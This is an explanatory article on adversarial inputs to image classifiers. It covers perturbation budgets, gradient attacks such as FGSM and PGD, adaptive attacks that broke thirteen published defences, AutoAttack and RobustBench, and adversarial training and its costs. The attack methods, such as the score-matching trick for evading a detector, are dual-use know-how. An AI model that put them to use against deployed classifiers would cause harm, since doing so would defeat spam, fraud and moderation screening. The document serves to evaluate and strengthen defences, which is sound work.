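# Layered defences against adversarial inputs to deployed classifiers

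## Adversarial inputs and how defences against them are tested

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Mail providers use classifiers to catch spam, banks to flag fraudulent payments, and online platforms to find images that break their rules. Many current classifiers are neural networks, functions with a great many adjustable numbers (parameters) that a developer fits to labelled examples. In 2013 and 2014 researchers showed that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can make such a model give a wrong answer, often with high confidence, even where a person would notice no difference. An input that an attacker has altered for this purpose is called an adversarial input.

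Operators who expect attacks combine several defences around a deployed classifier. They can train the model on adversarial inputs, process each input before the model receives it, withhold low-confidence answers, and monitor the traffic. Testing is needed to establish how much these defences help. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that other researchers soon broke, in large part because the inventors had tested them inadequately.

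### The perturbation budget

An input x is a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of colour photographs in ten classes of everyday objects and animals, each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels. The input is then a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial perturbation as a change δ, from the set the evaluator allows, for which the highest-scoring class of x + δ is not y.

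That set needs a limit. An attacker with no limit could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the evaluator assumes an attacker will make, and it means nothing without a distance. Two distances dominate the literature:

- The L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number in the list. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.
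- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets an attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little.

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues limit perturbations to 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they use 4/255 in L∞. These limits are conventions, small enough that the correct label should stay the same. A real attacker can also rotate an image, shift its colours or put a sticker on the object. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations within such limits necessary but not sufficient.

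### Why tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only a weighted sum to explain how a 3% change in each pixel could affect a classifier's output.

Suppose a model scores an input by multiplying each number x_i by a weight w_i and adding up the results. If the attacker adds δ_i to each number, the score moves by the sum of the products w_i · δ_i. Under an L∞ budget the attacker does best by moving every number the full distance ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the small contributions then point the same way, and the score moves by

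ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|),

which equals ε · m · n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the score is the log-odds of one class against another, as in logistic regression, a shift of 0.96 is enough to flip every answer that the model had given with less than about 72% confidence.

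Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each pixel moves by ε in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and with weights all of magnitude 0.01 the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why a classifier can cope well with a grainy photograph and still fail on a cleaner-looking one that an attacker has altered. Because the sum grows with n while ε stays fixed, an attacker can cause a larger shift when the input has more dimensions. Under an L2 budget, the best attack changes inputs more where the weights are larger, and the largest shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

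In a neural network, which is not a weighted sum, the gradient serves as a local substitute for the weights. It lists how fast the model's error changes as each input number changes, and developers can compute it quickly with the procedure they use to train networks. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input number by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign in a single step. With an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a simple one-stage classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%. The researchers also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large network, gave to an ImageNet photograph by altering the input by about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

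Linearity may not be the real cause, despite these results. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that networks behave less linearly along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear sum still helps explain why small changes accumulate, but it is less accurate about the exact shape of a deep network around an input. This is one reason attackers now take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each, as in projected gradient descent (PGD).

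### What the attacker knows, and what the evaluator counts

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be full scores or just a label. Black-box attackers must also limit their queries, since each one takes time or money and may attract attention. Evaluations of defences usually assume a white-box attacker, who can run the model as often as they like and so can do anything a black-box attacker can.

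Four measures recur in tests of these defences. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that a defence wrongly rejects or flags.

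Robust accuracy and attack success rate are easy to confuse. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 89.69% and a robust accuracy of 59.53%. An attacker who starts only from images that the network classifies correctly therefore succeeds on about 34% of them, not the 40% found by subtracting robust accuracy from 100%. A detector's false positive rate also matters, because a detector that rejects every input stops every attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, a service with a million legitimate requests a day turns away 50,000 of them.

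Robust accuracy is ideally the share of inputs that no perturbation within the budget can flip, but computing this exactly is intractable in general. Evaluators instead report the share that their particular attack failed to flip. This is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might flip more inputs. Certification methods, which prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, give a lower bound, though often a very loose one.

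A high robust accuracy can result from a strong model or a weak attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the results are sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. When several attacks are used, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends choosing the best attack separately for each image. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, but one attack makes it misclassify images 1 to 4 and another makes it misclassify images 5 to 8. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 20%.

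### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attacker reuses adversarial inputs made for an undefended model, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defender has completely specified the defence, and restricted only by the stated limits on the attacker. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can respond with a new attack.

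*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how static tests overstated the robustness of one defence. The defence compressed each image, rebuilt an approximation from the strongest components and classified that. Its inventors made adversarial inputs for an ordinary classifier, passed them through the compression and found that most no longer fooled the model. They reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST against attackers who could change 55 pixels. That figure was suspicious because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently. Tramèr and colleagues treated the compression and classifier as one function, took gradients through both and ran an existing attack. The median attack needed to change 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a model with no defence.

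A static test measures whether inputs built to fool one system also fool another. Attackers can instead design inputs against the deployed system's own defence, and someone will once that defence is worth defeating. Static tests still have some use as a sanity check, since a defence that fails one needs no further testing.

The field was slow to adopt adaptive testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that adaptive attackers evaded ten proposed detectors in 2017, and that the following year seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference were found to rely on gradient masking, which disrupts the attacker's gradients but doesn't remove the inputs that fool the classifier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues then published guidelines for evaluators in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defences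 that came with an adaptive test rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

### Thirteen defences that had mostly passed

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to illustrate different ideas, and broke all of them. Their inventors had already run adaptive evaluations on nearly all of them, but the compression defence was one of the exceptions. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031, which is nearly the same.

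| Defence | How it works | Reported by its inventors | After the attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals at each stage of the network | 50.0% robust accuracy | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many classifiers through a binary code | 57% robust accuracy | under 5% |
| The Odds Are Odd | Rejects inputs whose scores move under random noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
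| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | One detector per class, at a 5% false positive rate | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | The detectors also choose the class, at the same rate | 55% robust accuracy | 37% |

The Odds Are Odd is the most instructive of these. It relies on the observation that adversarial inputs behave strangely when noise is added to them, which was true of the inputs its developers had tried. PGD produces inputs on which the model is abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce inputs abnormally close to the boundary between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a legitimate image from another class, recorded its scores, and altered the attacked image until its scores matched. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only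 17% of the inputs. When they also averaged over the random noise while building the attack, the detector caught none.

Other evaluations failed for more mundane reasons. One team ran its attacks for only 10 steps, too few to converge. Another left an operation out of its own implementation of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought that asymmetrical adversarial training would hold up, because its inventors seemed to have done everything right. But the inventors' attack had the wrong goal. It raised the scores of all the detectors, although only the detector for the predicted class can reject an input, so it wasted much of the perturbation budget. Attacking each wrong class in turn fixed this.

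Some defences made classifiers less robust. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs it before classification. Combined with adversarial training, it had 32% robust accuracy, while adversarial training alone had over 40% on the same architecture.

The thirteen defences are not a random sample, so breaking all thirteen does not give a failure rate for defences in general. The attacks also did not reduce every defence's accuracy to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues say the underlying ideas may have some merit. But they did not choose the defences by outcome, and twelve of the thirteen teams that proposed them confirmed the results. The study makes it hard to trust a defence because its inventor tried and failed to break it.

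Tramèr and colleagues think no tool, however good, could replace attacks tailored to each defence. None of their strategies would have broken all thirteen defences: one defence required gradients averaged over 20,000 random perturbations, another the score-matching trick, and a third the removal of a numerically unstable step. They also argue informally that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it but is still not robust. This seems right for any fixed attack. The argument is weaker for existing tools that search over many attacks, although a defence that is not robust could still happen to resist every attack such a tool can try.

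### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed test still has obvious value if everybody runs the same one. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. It consists of four attacks with settings that the user does not touch:

- two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One raises the error measure used in ordinary training; the other works on the ratio between class scores, which stays informative when the model is extremely confident;
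- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries per image.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The variety matters, since one CIFAR-10 network had an apparent robust accuracy of 89.48% under the first version of PGD and 0.00% under the second.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. In the exception, it came within 0.03 points of a figure from an attack that needed far more computation. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard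 tool of RobustBench.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up around AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets, distance metrics and perturbation budgets, and its maintainers run the evaluation themselves. Each entry shows clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained with any attack. The maintainers admit only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because defences outside these limits tend to make the standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust.

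A robust accuracy score can be wrong even for attacks within the set limits. The paper introducing k-Winners-Take-All reported 52.4% for one network, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, had done much better than the gradient-based parts, a sign that the gradients were misleading. They restarted Square Attack 30 times and reduced the score to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defence and reached 0.16% on a network with a reported score of 50.0%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the other attacks.

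For an operator, the larger problem is that the leaderboard scores classifiers without any surrounding defences. AutoAttack cannot be run directly against a system that rejects suspicious inputs, and the admission rules exclude randomised systems. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark is too harsh in one respect, because AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a fair objection to using the leaderboard to predict real attacks, but it is weak evidence for the detectors, because AutoAttack does not try to evade them. The detector in *The Odds Are Odd* also looked good until someone designed an attack to evade it. Croce and colleagues say that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment.

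The attacks need checking too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that researchers often compare attacks using mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. Their framework, AttackBench, ranks implementations under the same conditions. Adaptive black-box attackers, probably the most common kind that a commercial service faces, have received little study, according to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026). The old gap between results from static and adaptive attacks has reappeared for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences it covers, although the original papers had reported rates near zero.

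*ATAC* (2025) proposes a correction that acts on inputs to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tests it against attackers who know every component, including the threshold that triggers the correction. One of these attacks deliberately triggers the correction while raising the error of the whole pipeline. An operator with several defences needs a similar test of the complete system.

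### Where the defences act

A platform that screens uploaded photographs can layer several defences. Before release, its engineers can use adversarial training, which changes the model's parameters. When a photograph arrives, preprocessing can compress or smooth it before the model scores it. A confidence threshold then determines whether the platform acts on the model's answer or passes the photograph to a person. These defences treat each input separately, while monitoring covers many at once. It compares recent uploads with the training data to detect drift, a change in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct labels. It also looks for accounts that send long runs of nearly identical images, as a black-box attacker searching for a working perturbation often has to.

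## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model, gives the altered inputs their correct labels and trains on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with their one-step attack. Most later work builds on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which used PGD instead.

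Adversarial training has held up better against strong attacks than most other defences. Several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke lost nearly all their reported robustness, whereas networks trained with PGD have usually lost only a few percentage points under harder tests. One likely reason is that adversarial training produces an ordinary network with usable gradients, so an attacker has no extra component to get around. However, it lengthens training, reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

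### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter every input first:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is training on what the attack found. If developers could bring the expression close to zero, perturbations in S would fool the model on only a few inputs, whichever attack produced them. This is what Mądry and colleagues mean by a guarantee. But PGD finds only a good approximation of the inner maximum.

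To test the strength of the adversarial examples that PGD finds, Madry and colleagues (2018) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, and none reached a much higher loss than the rest. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well. They reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for their method under AutoAttack. The difference can be larger. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a small image network, and measured 49.12% against 20-step PGD but 44.28% under AutoAttack.

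### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of images, often 128 of them. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. **Random start.** The developer adds a random amount between −ε and +ε to every number in every image.
2. **PGD update.** The developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every number by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
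3. **Projection.** Any number that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest value inside the budget. Numbers below 0 or above 1 go back to the valid range.
4. **Repetition.** The developer repeats the update and projection, recomputing the gradient each time.
5. **Weight update.** The developer computes the loss on the altered batch with the original labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

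The second and third operations together are the PGD formula, in which Π stands for the projection:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(gradient of L at x_t) )

For example, a colour value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8, can move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, steps of 2 move it to 107 and then to 109, which the projection returns to 108. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the image reverse the gradient's sign, in which case the next step takes it to 106. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10. Gonçalves and colleagues use ten steps of the same size, a common choice in current work.

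The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attacks. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, because a step against the gradient computed there also reduces the maximum loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial inputs fell steadily during training.

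### The cost of the attack

Ordinary training runs each batch through the network once and computes one set of gradients. Adversarial training with a 10-step attack repeats this ten more times before updating the parameters, so each training step takes about eleven times the computation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) similarly describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

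A single-step attack would reduce the computation to about two rounds. Mądry and colleagues tried this with the fast gradient sign method and found that, at large budgets, the network learned to handle the narrow set of inputs this method produces but gained no robustness against PGD. Adding a random start helps, but such training can still collapse partway through, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment with a budget of 16/255 in which the collapse came in the ninth epoch (an epoch is usually one pass through the training data).

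Lin traces the loss of robustness in single-step adversarial training to abnormal training inputs, which the attack has altered but which don't mislead the network. Training on them distorts the boundary between classes, which produces more of them. The network ends up relying on shortcuts that look robust to the single-step attack but fail against stronger ones. Lin's remedies are a penalty that suppresses the abnormal inputs and small changes to the network's weights that disrupt the shortcuts. Developers who use a method that needs less computation should therefore test against multi-step attacks throughout training, since the loss on their own training attack can still look good after the network has lost its robustness.

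### TRADES and the choice between clean and robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' objective trains only on altered images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues wanted one. They split robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Neither is easy to minimise directly, because each counts mistakes and a count has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with smooth quantities and proved that, for problems with two classes, the result is the tightest upper bound of its kind that holds for every distribution of data. Their method for many classes, called TRADES, extends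 the idea without the same proof. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · maximum over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's set of class probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the model's answers to the original and the altered image. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.

Implementations usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. If a model gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and the attack changes these to 60% and 40%, the model still classifies the photograph as a cat. But the divergence is about 0.31, so at β = 6 the second term adds 1.87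 to the loss and the first adds only 0.11. Training then moves the boundary away from the photograph, even though the model has not misclassified it.

Zhang and colleagues also change the attack within TRADES, adding a tiny amount of random noise to the image before running PGD. Without the noise, the two predictions would be identical and their divergence at its minimum, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would have no direction to follow.

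They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a further 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.

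It is less clear whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with inputs on a line, divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. In this example, however, a change within the attacker's budget can alter the correct label. A change of 8/255 should not alter the correct label of a photograph, so a classifier that does well on both measures should exist. The example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but the conflict on photographs may be due in large part to limited data and current networks.

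*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The paper used TRADES with 50 million synthetic training images on a vision transformer, a network design that came from language processing. With that much data, raising the penalty weight β from 2 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

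### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The entries below, from RobustBench, show how robust accuracy rose at a budget of 8/255, using the lowest figure listed for each model.

| Year | Main addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training, by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
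| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A revised network design, also with 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | A larger network and 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Evaluation attacks have become stronger, so comparing new results with the figures in older papers understates the progress. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy for TRADES against 20-step PGD, 3.5 points higher than its accuracy against AutoAttack.

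Much of the gain after 2019 seems to come from data. The second term of TRADES does not use labels, so developers can train on unlabelled images, and image generators can now supply as many as they need. Under a 40-step PGD attack, Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 56.85% robust accuracy when trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.77% when nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.16% to 94.40%. Without extra data or a much larger network, the older method still performs about as well as it did originally. Mądry and colleagues' network reached about 44% robust accuracy, and Gonçalves and colleagues' ResNet-18 was level with it in 2026. Their plug-in, which rescales the signals inside the network, raised this to 47.28%.

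*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a network with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. Its developers took the 2024 network in the table and, after training, added MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal signals. The 75.28% is the accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that uses a smooth approximation of MeanSparse to compute gradients reduces robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse.

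The same thing happened to two other MeanSparse models. One fell from 72.08% under AutoAttack to 68.94% under the adapted attack, compared with 71.07% for the underlying network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists the other at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% without MeanSparse. The apparent improvement disappeared in all three cases, so 75.28% is a poor choice as the record.

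RobustBench therefore ranked the 73.71% network first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy, for a large transformer that was not in RobustBench's April table. AutoAttack is a more suitable test for this network than for MeanSparse because the transformer has no added operation, but the figure is the developers' own.

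That model also took 10,000 epochs to train. Wu and colleagues report processing 3.18 batches of 1,024 images a second on a large cluster of specialised chips. If each epoch covered the usual 50,000 images, the run took about 43 hours. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and most operators work with far larger ones.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, so a reader can't easily tell how much accuracy was lost in making the model robust. Bunzel compared ordinary models with all 186 robust models on four of RobustBench's tracks. The most informative comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture, but many robust networks have no published ordinary version, so Bunzel used a related architecture for these.

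| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss against the matched architecture | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

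These figures come from the tables in *VanillaBench*, which are more reliable than some of its captions. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has at most 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

The 17.47-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the leading CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its ordinary stand-in. That implies the stand-in has 95.34% accuracy, exactly what he reports for it on CIFAR-10. A well-known ordinary network of the same family reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. He seems to have used the CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake, so the 13.96 points from the ten exact matches are a safer estimate.

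Other features of the comparison may understate the loss of accuracy. Many of the ordinary accuracies come from the papers that first introduced the architectures, or from early training recipes, whereas the best robust models were trained on tens of millions of additional images. Measured against the best ordinary model of any kind, the average loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 12.01 points, but it is 5.85 points for the ten most robust models.

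Whether an operator gains by trading clean accuracy for robustness depends on how often attacks occur. RobustBench lists an ordinary network at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. If a share a of all inputs are attacks within the budget and as strong as the benchmark's, this network gets 94.78% × (1 − a) of its inputs right. The 2024 network gets 93.68% × (1 − a) + 73.71% × a. The ordinary network therefore makes fewer mistakes overall when a is below about 1.5%. With Mądry and colleagues' network in place of the 2024 one, the threshold is about 15%. The calculation assumes that every mistake is equally serious and every attacker has white-box access. A missed attack is often much more serious than an ordinary mistake, which lowers the threshold, while weaker attackers raise it.

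### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

An operator can recover some of the lost accuracy by combining the outputs of two networks, for example by adding 80% of the robust network's probabilities to 20% of the ordinary network's. If an attacker makes the ordinary network completely sure of a wrong class, the mixture is still right as long as the robust network favours the correct class over that one by more than 25 percentage points, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. On an unaltered image, the ordinary network can correct the robust network's mistake if the robust network prefers its wrong answer by less than 25 points. The mixture therefore gains accuracy on unaltered images where the robust network is unsure, but loses accuracy on attacked images where the robust network is right by a narrow margin.

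MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, combines the two networks nonlinearly and needs no further training. RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 95.19%. Its robust accuracy is 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an adaptive version. A single robust network with the same architecture as its robust half, trained with the same number of synthetic images, has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS therefore gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy.

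This is a reasonable reply to *VanillaBench*, and Bunzel singles out MixedNUTS as the model closest to the best ordinary one, 4.27 points behind in clean accuracy. That figure belongs to Adaptive Smoothing, another mixing method, which has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS is 4.31 points behind. It is also only 0.15 points below the ordinary accuracy that Bunzel assigns to the architecture of its robust half, though its ordinary half is a different network and may do better than that alone. Mixtures have reduced the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they run two networks on every input. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached an even higher clean accuracy by itself, with much more training.

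### Perturbations outside the training budget

The objective covers only perturbations in S, and the sets defined by different distances overlap without containing one another. An L2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, or 127 steps out of 255. A network trained at an L∞ budget of 8/255 is trained only on changes of up to 8 steps per value. Conversely, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget.

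Mądry and colleagues found some carry-over between norms. Their MNIST network, trained at an L∞ budget of 0.3, stayed fairly accurate under L2 perturbations as large as 4.5, though they tested this only with PGD. Its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the L∞ perturbations exceeded 0.3, so robustness can fail suddenly even under slightly larger perturbations in the same norm.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten current networks from the L∞ leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, under L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations, where L1 distance is the sum of all the changes. The test is meant to support the paper's claim that a score for one distance hides worst-case failures. The claim is plausible, but the tests include budgets as large as 0.3 in L∞ and 2.0 in L2, about ten and four times the conventional limits. Failures at the largest budgets are of little use to an operator, because the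 altered image may no longer deserve its label.

Even a single distance measure allows very different attacks. An L1 budget of 4 lets an attacker change four colour values from 0 to 1, or spread the change thinly over the whole image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far any single value could move while keeping the total budget fixed. On ordinary networks, attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under limits of 32/255 or less. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks, depending on the attack and the model, so developers cannot assume that a network that resists concentrated L1 changes will also resist spread-out ones.

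Developers can train against several distances at once by making S the union of one set for each distance. In each training step, they run one attack per distance and keep each image's altered version with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues describe training against multiple attackers as a more exhaustive approximation of the inner maximisation. With three distances and ten attack steps for each, a training step needs 31 rounds of computation, compared with 11 for one distance.

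Defending against the union of perturbation sets is also harder. The union contains every perturbation in each separate set, so the attacker has more options and a network of the same size has more to learn. Robust accuracy against the union can't exceed the lowest of the scores for the separate distances, and it is often lower. An operator who compares such a network with an L∞ specialist only on the L∞ leaderboard will see its lower L∞ accuracy but not its robustness to other perturbations.

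Patches lie further outside the budgets usually used in training. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but an attacker can set all 75 of its colour values freely. The L∞ distance can be 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance can be up to 8.7. A developer who expects stickers or printed patches has to include them in S or rely on a different defence.

Adversarial training can also help with unforeseen image damage that no attacker has chosen. RobustBench ranks models on common corruptions, a set of degraded images that includes random noise. Two networks trained for L2 robustness at 0.5 classify 88.23% and 87.68% of the corrupted images correctly, with clean accuracies of 95.74% and 94.74%. A smaller network trained with random noise on half of each batch classifies 85.04% correctly, even though the test includes that type of noise. However, average accuracy on randomly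 degraded images is a far weaker test than one in which an attacker looks for the worst change.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks can also become less robust as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with a ResNet-18 trained on 10-step PGD and tested against 20-step PGD. Developers normally reduce the size of parameter updates at set points in training, and here the first reduction came at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on test images jumped immediately afterwards, then declined over the following epochs. This is robust overfitting, in which the network keeps fitting the attacks on its training images while its resistance to attacks on new images falls. It also occurs in multi-step training, unlike the sudden collapse that affects single-step training.

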